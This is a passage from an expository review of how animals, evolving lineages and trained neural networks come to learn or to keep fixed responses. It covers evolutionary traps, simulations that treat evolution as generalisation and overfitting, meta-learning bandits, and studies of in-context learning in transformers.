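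An animal can learn to avoid a deadly danger if it first survives a milder version. Small cane toads taste bad but do not carry enough poison to kill a northern quoll, a cat-sized Australian marsupial. Quolls that have eaten a small toad also avoid large ones. This protection depends on generalising from small toads to large ones, because a quoll that treated a large toad as a new kind of food would risk its life by trying it.

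Past experience of uncertainty can slow learning. If a food used to be good 95% of the time, two bad meals in a row would happen by chance only once in 400 pairs of meals, so they are strong evidence that something has changed. If it used to be good only half the time, equally strong evidence would take about nine bad meals in a row. Psychologists call the resulting persistence the partial reinforcement effect. Plant-eating mammals that are used to varying levels of toxins may therefore keep trying a harmful new plant for longer.

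Mistaken avoidance is hard to correct because an animal that stays away from something never finds out that it is good. Whether sampling is worthwhile depends on the risks and on how long the discovery stays useful. Suppose a familiar food yields 5 units a day. A new food has a 20% chance of yielding 20 units a day for the next ten days, and otherwise yields nothing. The familiar food gives a total of 50. An animal that tries the new food for one day, and goes back if it is bad, averages

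0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 45 = 76.

Sampling is therefore worthwhile, even though the new food is worse on average. If a bad sample were fatal, the sampler's average would drop to 40. If the food's quality changed at random every day, the first day's result would not help predict the next day's, and the sampler would average about 47. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* predicts that animals will readily sample new options if they evolved where conditions changed at a moderate rate and sampling carried little risk. A species from a habitat full of poisonous prey may ignore new prey that is safe to eat.

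Within a species, bold animals are more likely to discover a useful new food but also to approach a new danger, and some evidence suggests that they are slower to learn to avoid things. Conservationists can sometimes change what animals sample, for example by broadcasting attractive signals in good habitat to draw them away from places where they would breed badly.

Animals can also waste energy fleeing from harmless things, such as passing tourists. They can learn to ignore a regular stimulus that has no consequences (habituation), but a sudden loud noise, such as a gunshot, may make them more fearful each time they hear it. Habituation is dangerous if animals that grow used to people also become less wary of predators.

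### When learning deepens a trap

Learning makes a trap worse when a choice feels rewarding but reduces survival or reproduction. Cape gannets, large seabirds that normally catch live fish, have learned to follow fishing boats and eat the waste thrown overboard. The waste is poorer food than their natural prey and unsuitable for their chicks. But it is easy to get, so each successful trip strengthens the habit that a gannet would have to unlearn to escape the trap.

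More practice will not correct this mistake. Faster learning may even make a gannet adopt the habit sooner, as it would for the beaver that silences a loudspeaker with mud. The gannet's inherited sense of reward worked well when easily caught fish were also good food for chicks. A bird could learn to drop the habit only if it could detect the harm to its chicks and connect it with the food, or if it found something more rewarding that was also better for them.

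Learning can therefore help an animal escape one trap but lead it further into another. A quoll that eats a small toad feels ill, which is a useful warning about large toads. A gannet that follows a boat feels well fed, even though its chicks may be doing poorly. A species' general learning ability is thus a poor guide to whether it will escape a particular trap. Even people, who are unusually flexible learners, are strongly attracted to sugar and fat.

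### Do larger brains help introduced species?

People have moved many animals to places where their species had never lived, which lets biologists compare the species that settled with those that died out. Across 645 introductions of 195 bird species, birds with larger brains were more likely to establish themselves, even after researchers accounted for introduction effort and other factors known to affect success. *Smart Moves* found the same pattern in amphibians and reptiles, and points to similar results in mammals.

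Some results are exceptions. In Australasia, amphibians and reptiles with smaller brains were more successful, perhaps because food was too scarce to support a large brain. *How to behave when marooned* reports that brain size did not predict which of 40 crow and raven species had colonised islands. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no detectable effect of brain size on which parrots became established in the United States (p = 0.341). The only significant factor was how long ago people had introduced them (p = 0.002). The parrot analysis was simple and left out the number of birds released, so it is weak evidence against the broader pattern.

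Brain size is also an uncertain measure of learning. *To pull or push?* (Szabó and Exnerová, 2026) cites several studies that link it to performance in cognitive tests, but a larger brain does not always mean better cognition. Species with large brains may also differ from others in lifespan, diet or rate of breeding, any of which could affect whether they settle. The comparison across species does not show that the successful animals succeeded because of something they learned.

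It can also be unclear which came first, the large brain or the variable environment. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, compared more than 1,200 bird species and found larger brains, relative to body size, in those exposed to more variable environments. Their reconstruction of the birds' evolution fits the idea that larger brains evolved after species moved into more seasonal regions. The alternative is that large-brained species were better able to move there. Deliberate introductions partly avoid this problem because the animals' brain size evolved before they arrived.

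### Birds that try new foods

A more direct approach is to count how often wild birds do something new. Ducatez and three co-authors (2020) collected more than 3,800 reports of new feeding behaviour from 204 ornithology journals for *Behavioural plasticity is associated with reduced extinction risk in birds*. In one report, warblers ate dormant flies inside a heated milking parlour during a cold spell. In another, cormorants timed their fishing to catch fish confused by the currents from ferry propellers.

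In a comparison of 8,641 species, those with at least one reported innovation had a lower risk of extinction. Among the 1,248 species with reported innovations, those with more reports relative to how much they had been studied were also at lower risk. Innovative species were also more likely to have stable or growing populations. The results were similar whether the innovation was a new technique or a new food.

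Bird species that are watched more closely can seem more innovative, so the researchers adjusted for the number of scientific papers on each species. They also adjusted for body size, generation length, diet, habitat, migration and whether the species lived on islands or in cities. The association remained in most of their models when they left out species with ten or fewer papers. However, observers have more chances to see unusual behaviour in common birds than in rare ones, and adjusting for the number of papers may not fully correct for this. Rarity could therefore partly explain why a species has few recorded innovations, as well as being a sign of extinction risk.

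A report of a new behaviour also doesn't show that the behaviour helped the animal. The database includes a Himalayan griffon, a vulture that normally eats carrion, feeding on pine needles. Studies that tracked animals' survival provide better evidence of a benefit. After a marine heatwave in Western Australia, dolphins that used sponges as foraging tools were more likely to survive than those that did not.

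In birds, innovation was linked to a lower extinction risk from habitat destruction, but not from invasive species or overexploitation, such as hunting. This makes sense because the researchers counted only feeding behaviour, and a new food can replace one that disappeared with the forest but is little help against a hunter. Highly innovative animals also tend to breed slowly, so losing adults harms their populations more. This may explain why many parrots, primates and whales are endangered despite their flexible behaviour.

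Even the result for habitat loss is not clear-cut. Of the 2,593 bird species that faced at least one of these three threats, 1,406 faced at least two. The researchers could not isolate the effect of each threat, so they compared species exposed to each threat with species that were not. The result fits the idea that flexible feeding protects birds from habitat loss, but this comparison cannot rule out some other difference between the groups as the explanation.

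### Introduced flies that learned no better

Animals can succeed in a new region for reasons other than better learning, as the introduced fly *Drosophila subobscura* illustrates. Fewer than 12 flies founded the South American population, which appeared in Chile in the late 1970s and spread along the coast. About 30 years later, *Introduced Drosophila subobscura populations perform better than native populations* compared flies from six places in Chile with flies from five in Europe.

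The Chilean flies laid an average of 126 eggs per test, 72 of them on the correct medium, compared with 69 and 39 for the European flies. In both groups, about 55–58% of the eggs laid in the first eight hours were on the correct medium, and about 53–54% of those laid in the next twelve.

Chile may not have been very new to the flies. The species already lived in European towns, and the places where people accidentally carry insects are often similar to the insects' original homes. The flies may also have left behind some of their enemies and competitors, which would have let them put more energy into eggs. Better learning may instead have evolved soon after they arrived and later disappeared, but the researchers think this is less likely.

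The test covered one simple task over less than a day, so it cannot show how much learning helped the founders find food, mates or safe places to lay eggs. But in a study that recorded only the number of eggs on the correct medium, the Chilean flies would have appeared to learn better. The comparisons of introduced birds have a similar weakness, because a species can establish itself through rapid breeding or a familiar climate as well as through learning.

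## How can selection on past environments prepare a design for new ones?

Australian bush rats can defend themselves against some predators they have never met, because those predators resemble familiar ones. But selection can't favour a trait for benefits that will come only in a future environment, and it tends to remove variation that is useless now, even if it might have been useful later. So it is puzzling that a design shaped by past environments should ever do well in a new one.

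Watson and Szathmáry (2016) suggest in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that learning theory can help to explain how selection on past environments prepares a design for new ones. Learning theory studies how a system that improves in small steps can use past experience to guide later behaviour. Like evolution, a learner has no foresight, but a program that has learned to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats can sort new ones if it has picked up what the old ones had in common (generalisation). A program that is too simple misses the pattern (underfitting). One that fits its examples too closely also picks up incidental details, such as the grass behind most of the dogs, and makes mistakes on new photographs (overfitting).

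Varied examples help a system handle new cases because the incidental details of one example seldom recur in the next. Limiting the system's complexity, which machine learning researchers call regularisation, also helps because the system cannot record every incidental detail. Such a system tends to capture what its examples share, and it succeeds in new cases with the same structure.

Watson (2016), in *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, gives the example of limb length. Mutations can change whether an animal's forelimbs and hindlimbs vary separately or together. If past selection has linked them, a single mutation can make the animal taller. If they vary separately, extra height takes several mutations, and an animal with only some of them may be worse off than one with none. But the link would be a hindrance in an environment that favoured long hindlimbs and short forelimbs.

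### Circuits with changing goals

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested whether changing environments can produce this kind of readiness. They simulated the evolution of electronic circuits with four inputs (x, y, w and z), one output and up to twelve simple components. Each input was on or off, giving 16 combinations. A circuit's fitness was the share of these for which it gave the right output.

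One goal was

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z).

XOR is on when its two inputs differ, so the output should be on if either pair differs. A related goal replaced one XOR with EQ, which is on when the inputs match:

(x EQ y) OR (w XOR z).

These goals require different outputs for eight of the 16 input combinations, but both involve comparing the inputs within each pair and then combining the results. Some populations evolved towards one fixed goal for 100,000 generations. Others evolved towards a goal that changed every 20 generations, switching between related goals.

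Within a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could adapt to each new goal with one or two mutations, often in a single generation. Populations that had evolved with a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt when it changed. The circuits evolved with changing goals contained a separate block for each part of the task. Mutations at a few positions in the genome could turn an XOR block into an EQ block with little effect on the rest of the circuit.

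The results so far show only memory of earlier goals. To test for generalisation, the researchers mixed equal numbers of circuits from the two kinds of population and gave them a goal new to both. Descendants of the circuits evolved under changing goals took over in about 75% of runs when the goal combined familiar parts in a new way, and in about 70% when one part was unfamiliar. With no advantage, they would have taken over in half.

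The researchers also evolved RNA molecules to fold into target shapes made of several loops. Molecules that had evolved with changing targets won 68% of contests over new combinations of familiar loops, but had no significant advantage when part of the target was unfamiliar. How far a system generalises therefore depends partly on how it is built.

The circuits' advantage disappeared when the new goal was a random function. Only 520 of the 65,536 possible functions of four inputs can be calculated by handling x and y in one block, w and z in another, and then combining the two results. A random goal therefore almost never has the structure the circuits had evolved to exploit. Populations whose goals switched between random functions usually evolved no design that could adapt quickly to both. A few unrelated goals had solutions only a few mutations apart, and populations could evolve to switch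 between those, but they adapted poorly to anything new.

The adaptable circuits also usually contained more components than the task required. When the researchers stopped changing the goal and added slight selection for smaller circuits, the circuits' adaptability declined sharply within a few tens of generations.

These circuits did not adjust during their lives. After a switch, a circuit and its descendants gave wrong answers until a mutation corrected them. The experiment is therefore about how quickly a lineage can evolve again, which helps only if the lineage survives long enough.

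### Protection against overfitting

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, asked what makes selection generalise instead of memorising past environments. They simulated a network of genes that influence one another's activity and turn an embryo's starting pattern into an adult body. Each body had four parts, such as wings and antennae, and each part had two useful forms. They set aside half of the 16 combinations because they were mirror images of the others. The population evolved under selection for only three of the remaining eight.

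A mutation spread only if it improved the match with the current target. To find out what the network had learned, the researchers kept its connections fixed, gave it 5,000 random starting patterns and counted the bodies that developed. They measured the mismatch between these bodies and a set of targets as

the sum of (O − E)² / E,

where O is the observed share of each body and E is the expected share. Training error compares the bodies with the three past targets, and test error compares them with all eight. Suppose each of the eight should make up an equal share. A network that produced only the three past targets, in equal numbers, would have a test error of 1.67. One that produced all eight equally often would have a test error of 0.

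The rate of environmental change affected which bodies the network produced, but no rate was enough to produce all eight. When the target changed every two generations, the network produced a compromise body that combined the most common form of each part and matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million generations, the network produced only the first target. When it changed every 40,000 generations, the network produced all three past targets and, less often, three new bodies from the set of eight.

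The researchers then fixed the interval at 20,000 generations and followed both errors over time. Test error fell at first but later rose, while training error kept falling, so the network was overfitting. Accidental patterns are unavoidable with only three targets. For example, front and hind wings might appear together in two of the three, and a network could learn this as a rule. More targets would make such accidents less misleading, much as some artificial networks generalise only after training on enough different tasks.

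Machine learning researchers have several ways to reduce overfitting, and Kouvaris and colleagues tried their evolutionary counterparts. One was to add random noise to the target in each generation, so that selection could not fit its details exactly. The other was to make connections between genes costly, as they would be if an organism had to spend energy on producing regulatory proteins. Fitness was then

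match with the target − λ × cost of connections,

where λ sets how much the cost matters. In one version, the cost of a connection was the square of its strength. In another, it was the strength itself, ignoring whether the connection was positive or negative.

Removing a connection of strength 0.1 lowers the squared cost by 0.01 but the plain cost by 0.1. The squared cost therefore mainly shrinks strong connections, while the plain cost can eliminate weak ones. The patterns within each body part were the same every time and produced stronger connections, so many of the weak ones reflected accidental patterns in the three targets.

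Noise delayed overfitting but did not prevent it, and test error fell no lower than 0.34. The squared penalty stopped test error from rising again, but the network still could not produce one of the eight bodies. With the plain penalty, test error fell to zero and the network produced all eight. When the researchers kept each network's connections fixed and let the starting patterns evolve, the lineages that had evolved with noise or either penalty reached new targets faster than those that had evolved without them.

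How well the plain cost worked depended on its strength. Test error was zero when λ was 0.22, but at 0.4 the pressure to remove connections was so strong that the network learned nothing. The researchers chose the levels of cost and noise that worked best in the test environments. Selection could not do this because it does not act on performance in those environments. The plain cost also suited this problem especially well because the body parts could combine freely. If hind wings were useful only alongside front wings, a connection between them would carry real information, and removing it could do harm.

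### Does generalisation require simplicity?

Selection can limit complexity without an explicit penalty. In *Fitness and Overfitness*, Rappeport and Nitzan (2025) simulated competition between inherited rules that turned an environmental cue into a response. The more complex rules had more adjustable numbers. In any one generation, the fittest rule was usually one of the most complex, but it tended to be a different rule each time because complex rules could fit chance events that did not recur. Over many generations, the winning rules were usually about as complex as the pattern in the environment.

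Recent work on artificial networks complicates the argument for simplicity. As a network grows, its errors on new data can fall, rise as it becomes just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and then fall again as it grows much larger. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, argues that the same should be true of evolution. A very large system can fit past data in many ways, and a search is more likely to find the simple ones because they take up more of the space of possibilities. On this view, a design can have many adjustable parts and still generalise, as long as the solution it reaches is simple.

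Frank predicts that organisms with more complex gene regulation will generalise better, but he presents no new data. Much of his evidence comes from artificial networks. Selection searches differently from training, so it might not find simple solutions as readily. Rappeport and Nitzan's result does not settle the question either, because their detailed tests used small, simple rules.

### Plasticity despite selection against it

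*How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* uses a simple model to show how plasticity can evolve even when conditions stay the same for thousands of generations and selection should therefore remove any plasticity that has a drawback.

Each simulated animal inherited two numbers, a and b, and developed a trait P in response to a cue C:

P = a + b × C.

If b is 0, the trait is fixed, whatever the cue C. The population met ten environments, each with its own cue. The best trait was always 6 − 2C, so an animal with a = 6 and b = −2 would have the best trait in all ten. The penalty for plasticity was 0.1 times the size of b, in the same units as the distance from the best trait.

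In an environment where the cue is 2, for example, the best trait is 2. An animal with a = 2 and b = 0 matches it exactly and loses nothing. The ideal plastic animal also matches it, but loses 0.2. If the cue then changes to 0, the best trait becomes 6. The fixed animal now misses by 4, while the plastic one still loses only 0.2. But this later advantage could not affect selection in the earlier environment.

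When each environment lasted about 4,000 generations, mutations that increased plasticity could spread soon after each change, because the better match outweighed the penalty for plasticity. Once the animals matched the best trait, they could improve only by avoiding the penalty, so selection removed the plasticity. The population then had to adapt again at the next change.

When the researchers instead made mutations 100 times smaller, the population evolved too slowly to lose its plasticity before the environment changed. Selection in the next environment could then build on the remaining plasticity, and the population eventually evolved the ideal rule. The same happened in a version with even smaller mutations and environments that lasted 40,000 generations, although the whole population shared one genotype at a time. That result counts against the usual explanation, in which plastic and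 fixed lineages coexist through several environments until the plastic ones win.

The researchers compare this to learning rate, which in machine learning is how much a system changes in response to each example. Suppose a system updates an estimate by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + r × (example − old estimate),

and the examples alternate between 0 and 10. If the learning rate r is 1, the estimate jumps between 0 and 10 and always fits only the latest example. If r is 0.01, it settles within 0.03 of 5, so it reflects both. In evolution, the counterpart of r is the amount of genetic change that builds up in each environment. Smaller mutations, weaker selection and shorter-lived environments should all reduce it. Even with the larger mutations, plasticity evolved when the environment changed every generation.

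A low learning rate does not always produce a good general solution. If the target is sometimes 0 and sometimes 10, an estimate of 5 fits neither. Similarly, when Kouvaris and colleagues changed the targets every two generations, the result was a compromise body that matched none of them. The plastic animals probably avoided this problem because they had a cue to which environment they were in, so one rule could be right in all ten environments.

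In the model, rare environmental change favours a fixed response only if the population has time to fit each environment fully. A slowly evolving population may not, even in thousands of generations. This result is relevant only if plasticity has some disadvantage within each environment, because without one, plasticity evolved in the model whatever the learning rate. Biologists have rarely found that maintaining plasticity is itself a disadvantage, but unreliable cues could have a similar effect. The model also covers only cued plasticity, so it does not show that learning would evolve in the same way.

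An animal with the ideal rule could respond correctly to cues its ancestors had never met, as long as the best trait was still 6 − 2C. If the relationship reversed and the best trait became 6 + 2C, the same animal would miss by 8 at a cue of 2. An animal with a fixed trait of 4, the average of the old best traits, would miss by only 6. A rule that generalises well can therefore do worse than a fixed response when the relationship between the cue and the best trait changes.

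### Is the parallel with learning only formal?

Selection can be called learning because, in a simple case, its equation exactly matches Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change beliefs. Under selection, each type's new share of the population is proportional to its old share multiplied by its fitness. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. For example, two equally common types with fitness values of 0.9 and 0.3 will make up 75% and 25% of the next generation, and two equally likely hypotheses under which the evidence had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 will also end up at 75% and 25%.

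This match alone can't show that evolution will generalise. It describes how existing types become more or less common, but not how mutation produces new ones or whether past and future environments have anything in common.

*Evolutionary Connectionism* replies that selection can change the connections between genes in the same way that a simple kind of learning changes connections in a neural network. The parallel between evolution and learning has also led to testable predictions. Kouvaris and colleagues used machine learning theory to predict that noise would have much the same effect as the squared cost, and that the plain cost would work better when body parts could vary independently. Their simulations confirmed both predictions.

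That is good evidence that the parallel is useful, but the simulated gene network works much like an artificial neural network, so it is less surprising that the same remedies helped both. The models are also tiny compared with any organism. The researchers built shared structure into the environments they used to test generalisation, so the results cannot show how often natural environments share such structure. If a new environment has nothing in common with past ones, a general rule does not help, although producing varied offspring (bet-hedging) might.

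Tests on living organisms would be more convincing. Parter and colleagues predict that lineages from constant habitats will adapt to new conditions less readily than lineages from habitats that vary in a regular way. Frank predicts that yeast will generalise better than bacteria because yeast has more complex gene regulation.

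## When does training produce a machine that learns instead of a fixed rule?

The circuits that Parter and colleagues evolved could meet a new goal only through further mutations. Engineers can train a machine that keeps adapting after training ends, but training does not always produce one, even when they design it to. Learning emerges under largely the same conditions as in animals. The best response has to differ from one task to the next, and experience has to reveal it soon enough to be useful. With machines, it also matters which strategy is easier to acquire, because a network often adopts that one even if another would eventually work better.

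### Two loops

In the inner loop of meta-learning, a network works on one task, such as finding out which arm of a slot machine pays more, and changes its choices as results come in. In the outer loop, a training program runs the network on many such tasks and adjusts its weights to raise its total earnings per task.

A network can learn during the inner loop with fixed weights if it has some other form of memory. A recurrent network carries part of its activity from one step to the next. If its input at each step includes its last action and the reward that followed, then with suitable weights, a bad result alters this activity in a way that changes the network's next choice.

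The outer loop favours high earnings however the network achieves them, so the network doesn't have to learn. With some settings of the weights, its behaviour doesn't depend on past rewards at all. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, calculated when such a fixed rule is the best possible, and then checked whether training would produce it.

### A safe arm and a risky arm

Their main task is a slot machine with two arms, and the agent gets T pulls in its lifetime. The safe arm always pays 0. The risky arm's average payout, μ, is fixed within a lifetime but is drawn afresh for each new one from a bell curve centred on −1. The curve's standard deviation measures how much lifetimes differ. Individual payouts also vary around μ, and the more they vary, the more pulls the agent needs to estimate it.

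Since the risky arm loses 1 per pull on average, an agent that cannot learn should always choose the safe one. The risky arm is still better in about 2% of lifetimes at a spread of 0.5, 16% at 1 and 31% at 2.

An agent that can learn pulls the risky arm n times, then keeps to whichever arm seems better. Its expected earnings are

−n + (T − n) × E[μ × P(estimate > 0)].

The first term is the average loss from exploring. In the second term, P is the probability that the agent's estimate of μ is above 0 after n pulls, in which case it chooses the risky arm. E is an average over lifetimes. The estimate starts at −1 and moves towards the average payout the agent has seen, more slowly if payouts are noisy. The best number of exploratory pulls is the n that maximises the expression.

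Without noise, one pull would reveal μ exactly. Under the formula, exploring would then be worthwhile in any life of at least 4 pulls if the spread is 2, or at least 14 if it is 1. If the spread is 0.5, the risky arm is so rarely better that a life would have to last at least 237 pulls for exploring to be worthwhile.

Noise can make learning worse than a fixed choice even when lifetimes differ a good deal. With a spread of 1, a life of 100 pulls and no noise, an agent that explores once gains 7.2 on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the agent does best by exploring twice, which gains 2.3 on average. If the standard deviation is 2, any amount of exploration loses on average, so the agent should always choose the safe arm, even though the other arm is better in 16% of lifetimes. With the same noise but a life of 1,000 pulls, it should explore about 17 times.

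Lange and Sprekeler conclude that a fixed response can be best either because the best action hardly varies or because it varies but takes too long to discover. The second reason is easy to overlook because it applies to behaviour that an animal or machine would benefit greatly from adapting if it had the time.

### Networks near the boundary

The researchers trained small recurrent networks under many combinations of spread and noise, with several lifetime lengths. They then tested the networks on machines whose safe arm was better and counted pulls of the risky one. The networks explored about as much as the amount given by the formula. The same sharp boundary separated the conditions in which they learned from those in which they never tried the risky arm. With longer lifetimes, the networks learned under more conditions.

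The boundary is sharp because a little exploration can be worse than either none or slightly more. With a spread of 1, noise of 1.5 and 100 pulls, never exploring earns 0. Exploring once loses about 0.2, because one noisy payout is poor evidence, but exploring two or three times gains about 0.2.

Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks just inside the region where learning was best, using different random starting weights but the same training conditions. Some networks never pulled the risky arm, while the others explored by widely varying amounts. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted similar strategies.

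Training changes a network in small steps, so one that has stopped exploring may never start again. Kozielska and Weissing's foragers faced a similar obstacle, since sampling didn't help them until their networks could use the information it provided. Near the boundary between conditions that produce learning and those that produce a fixed rule, the training conditions are therefore not enough to predict whether a particular network will learn. An average over many networks would also be misleading, because it could suggest moderate exploration even if no network explored moderately.

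### Short and long lives in a maze

In a second experiment, agents moved around a small grid containing three invisible rewards. The smallest reward was in the same place in every lifetime. The medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest in any of 11 places further away. Each time an agent found a reward, it returned to its starting corner and could go back for more.

Agents trained for short lives walked straight to the small reward again and again. Agents trained for somewhat longer lives searched for the medium reward first, and those trained for the longest lives searched for the largest. Once this last group found the largest reward, they took a shorter route back to it. They switched to the small reward near the end of life, when there was no time for another long trip.

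These strategies transferred poorly to other lifetimes. When the researchers gave agents more or less time than they had trained with, earnings per step fell as the difference grew. An agent trained for a short life did not begin to explore when given a longer one. Lange and Sprekeler point out that this could be a problem in robotics, where engineers may want a robot to adapt within a few trials so that it does not damage itself. Training it so briefly could teach it not to explore at all.

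This is early work on small recurrent networks, with 48 memory units for the slot machine and 256 for the maze. It shows that meta-learning can produce a fixed rule, but the exact boundaries between learning and a fixed rule are specific to these tasks.

### In-context learning without meta-training

Large language models train mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary text. Nobody designed this training to make them learn new tasks during use, but in 2020 GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network that can refer directly to earlier parts of its input instead of carrying all the information forward in its internal activity.

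In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated which features of the training data produce in-context learning. They trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth whose label the network had to predict. Each character usually kept the same label throughout training, so a network could store the labels in its weights (in-weights learning). In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had also appeared three times among the first eight, so a network could instead find the label in its input (in-context learning).

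The researchers used two tests to tell these strategies apart. One paired unfamiliar characters with arbitrary labels, so the network could answer only from its input. The other used a familiar character that was missing from the input, so the network could answer only from stored knowledge. Networks relied more on their input when more of the training sequences were bursty, when there were 1,600 kinds of character instead of 100, and when a character's label could differ between sequences but not within one. This fits the conditions for learning in animals, since bursts make recent experience useful, rare characters make stored answers harder to acquire, and changing labels make those answers less reliable.

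Most of the networks could either recall stored labels or learn new ones from the input, but not both. Networks could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions that words have in natural language. These networks stored the labels of the common characters.

Recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance on the in-context test, so the type of network matters as well as the data. Lange and Sprekeler's recurrent networks had learned to learn, but only because their training tasks could hardly be solved any other way.

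### Varying stability and cue reliability

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, extended the comparison with evolution by directly varying environmental stability (how much the task stays the same from one training step to the next) and cue reliability (how accurately the examples in the input indicate the current task). They trained small four-layer transformers on two kinds of task.

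In one, the input gives ten points on a wave,

y = A sin(x + φ),

and the network has to predict the height of the wave at another point. The researchers made the cues less reliable by adding noise to the ten heights. After each training step, they updated the height of the wave (A) and its position (φ) by the rule

new value = α × old value + (1 − α) × fresh random value.

If α is 0, every step brings an unrelated wave. If α is 1, the wave never changes.

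The other task uses Omniglot, the set of 1,623 handwritten characters also used in the 2022 experiments. Each character has a current label, 0 or 1, which can flip between training steps. The input shows two labelled characters and asks for the label of a third image, which shows one of those two characters. The researchers varied how often labels flipped. They also varied how often the labels in the input were correct, from 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing, to 100%.

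To find out which strategy a network used, they gave it examples from a task that conflicted with the current one. They then compared its answer with the answer the examples implied and with the answer that was correct in the current training environment. The preference score is

S = error against the training answer / (error against the training answer + error against the input's answer).

If a network's answer misses the input's answer by 0.1 and the training answer by 0.4, its score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which indicates that it relies mainly on the input. A score near 0 indicates that it relies on stored knowledge. A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because a network that had learned nothing could also score 0.5.

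After 50,000 training steps, stable tasks favoured in-weights learning, and volatile tasks with reliable cues favoured in-context learning. (One heading in the paper's results reverses the first finding, but the data clearly support it as stated here.) In the wave task, the preference for the input fell steeply as stability rose. In the character task, this preference depended mainly on cue reliability until α, which in this task is the correlation between a character's labels at successive steps, exceeded about 0.95.

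The character task may have had to be so stable because the network would otherwise have few chances to store a label before it changed. At α = 0.95, a label flips every 40 steps on average. Each step used 128 sequences, so if the queries covered all 1,623 characters evenly, a given character would come up about once every 13 steps, or about three times before its label flipped.

The wave task does not test stability alone, because its update rule also narrows the range of waves. The rule averages old and new values, so heights and positions vary only a third as much at α = 0.8 as at α = 0. This makes a single stored wave a better guess, regardless of how slowly the waves change. Part of the shift towards in-weights learning may therefore come from the reduced variety. The character task avoids this problem, since both labels remain equally common at every level of stability below 1.

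### The exception at perfect reliability

In the character task, networks with perfectly reliable cues kept relying on the input even when the labels never changed. In an animal, we would expect selection to remove plasticity under these conditions if maintaining it had any drawback. Ku and colleagues suggest that maintaining in-context learning may have almost no drawback for a transformer, or that memorising 1,623 labels may be too difficult to be worthwhile.

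The two explanations are compatible. The training objective measures only errors in the network's answers, and copying a label that is always correct produces no errors. Once a network copies labels well, memorising them too would reduce its errors very little.

### When in-context learning fades

A network's strategy can also change during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2022 experiments but trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then declined as the networks came to rely on stored labels. Training error kept falling, so a developer who watched only training error would not have noticed the decline.

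This happened even though the input always contained the answer. Singh and colleagues suggest that matching two different drawings of a character is slightly imprecise, which gives stored labels a small advantage in the long run. Deeper networks did not prevent the decline, but more characters slowed it. A penalty on large weights, set at the right strength, seemed to stop it altogether, though these networks stored few or no labels. The researchers did not test large language models.

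Ku and colleagues saw the same order in their character task when labels were fully stable, with in-context learning first and in-weights learning later. In the wave task at α = 0.8, the order was reversed. The networks first relied on a stored approximation of the wave and only later on the points in their input, especially when those points were accurate.

### The cheaper strategy comes first

Ku and colleagues explain both orders by how hard each strategy is to learn. In the character task, a network that uses the input needs only to match two images and copy a label, whereas in-weights learning requires memorising 1,623 labels. In the wave task, storing one average wave is easy, but working out a new wave from ten points requires something like a statistical regression.

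They measured how hard each strategy was to learn by training networks in settings where only that strategy would work well, and adding up the errors over the whole of training. A strategy that the network learns slowly has a larger total, even if it is perfect by the end. In-context learning had the lower total in the character task and in-weights learning had the lower total in the wave task, which matches the order in which the two strategies appeared in each task.

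This could still have been a coincidence, since there were only two tasks. The researchers therefore made in-weights learning easier by reducing the number of characters, while keeping labels very stable and cues 95% reliable. Covering all 1,623 characters at least once takes about 13,000 random queries on average, while covering 100 takes about 520. Networks trained on the full set relied more on the input than on stored labels throughout training. Those trained on 100 characters first relied on stored labels, with a preference score below 0.2, and later switched to the input.

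This is good evidence that how hard a strategy is to learn affects which one comes first. It is less clear why the networks with 100 characters switched at all, given that labels flipped only once every 2,000 steps on average and the cues were wrong 5% of the time. The training schedule may have contributed, because the researchers gradually reduced the size of each weight change. That would have made new labels harder to store late in training, while copying from the input would have worked as before.

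### Competing strategies with shared parts

The payoff models treat learning and a fixed response as separate alternatives, but in a network they can share parts. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined two-layer transformers in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. After in-context learning faded, the networks used stored knowledge to recognise which label belonged to a character, but could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the input.

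Suppose training always paired character X with label 24 and character Y with label 25, but the input now pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. A network that learns in context labels X as 25. Late in training, the network labels X as 24, copying that label from beside Y. If 24 is missing from the input, the network at that stage does little better than chance.

Both strategies used the second layer to copy a label from the input. The first layer determined which label the second copied, and its role changed as in-context learning faded. The shared second layer helps explain why in-context learning appeared at all. Networks trained on data that only in-context learning could solve learned very slowly, but they learned quickly when the researchers gave them a second layer from a network that had finished ordinary training.

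In-context learning lasted when the researchers used exactly the same drawing of the character in the input and the query. Matching was then exact, so the later strategy no longer had an advantage. This agrees with Ku and colleagues' exception at perfect cue reliability. If both strategies eventually work equally well, the network tends to keep the one it learned first.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, give a more mathematical account. In one of their tasks, a network is shown coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. It trains on D urns. It can memorise the proportions of colours in each one and work out which urn the balls came from, or it can estimate the proportions directly from the balls. Memorising gives better predictions for familiar urns, but estimation is simpler and also works for new ones.

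They model the network's preference for memorising after N training steps as

c × N^(1 − a) × (reduction in error) − (extra complexity),

where c and a are constants fitted to each task. A positive value favours memorising. At first N is small and the complexity penalty dominates, so the network generalises. As training continues, the benefit of lower error grows until the network switches. Solving for the switching time gives

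N = [extra complexity / (c × reduction in error)]^(1/(1 − a)).

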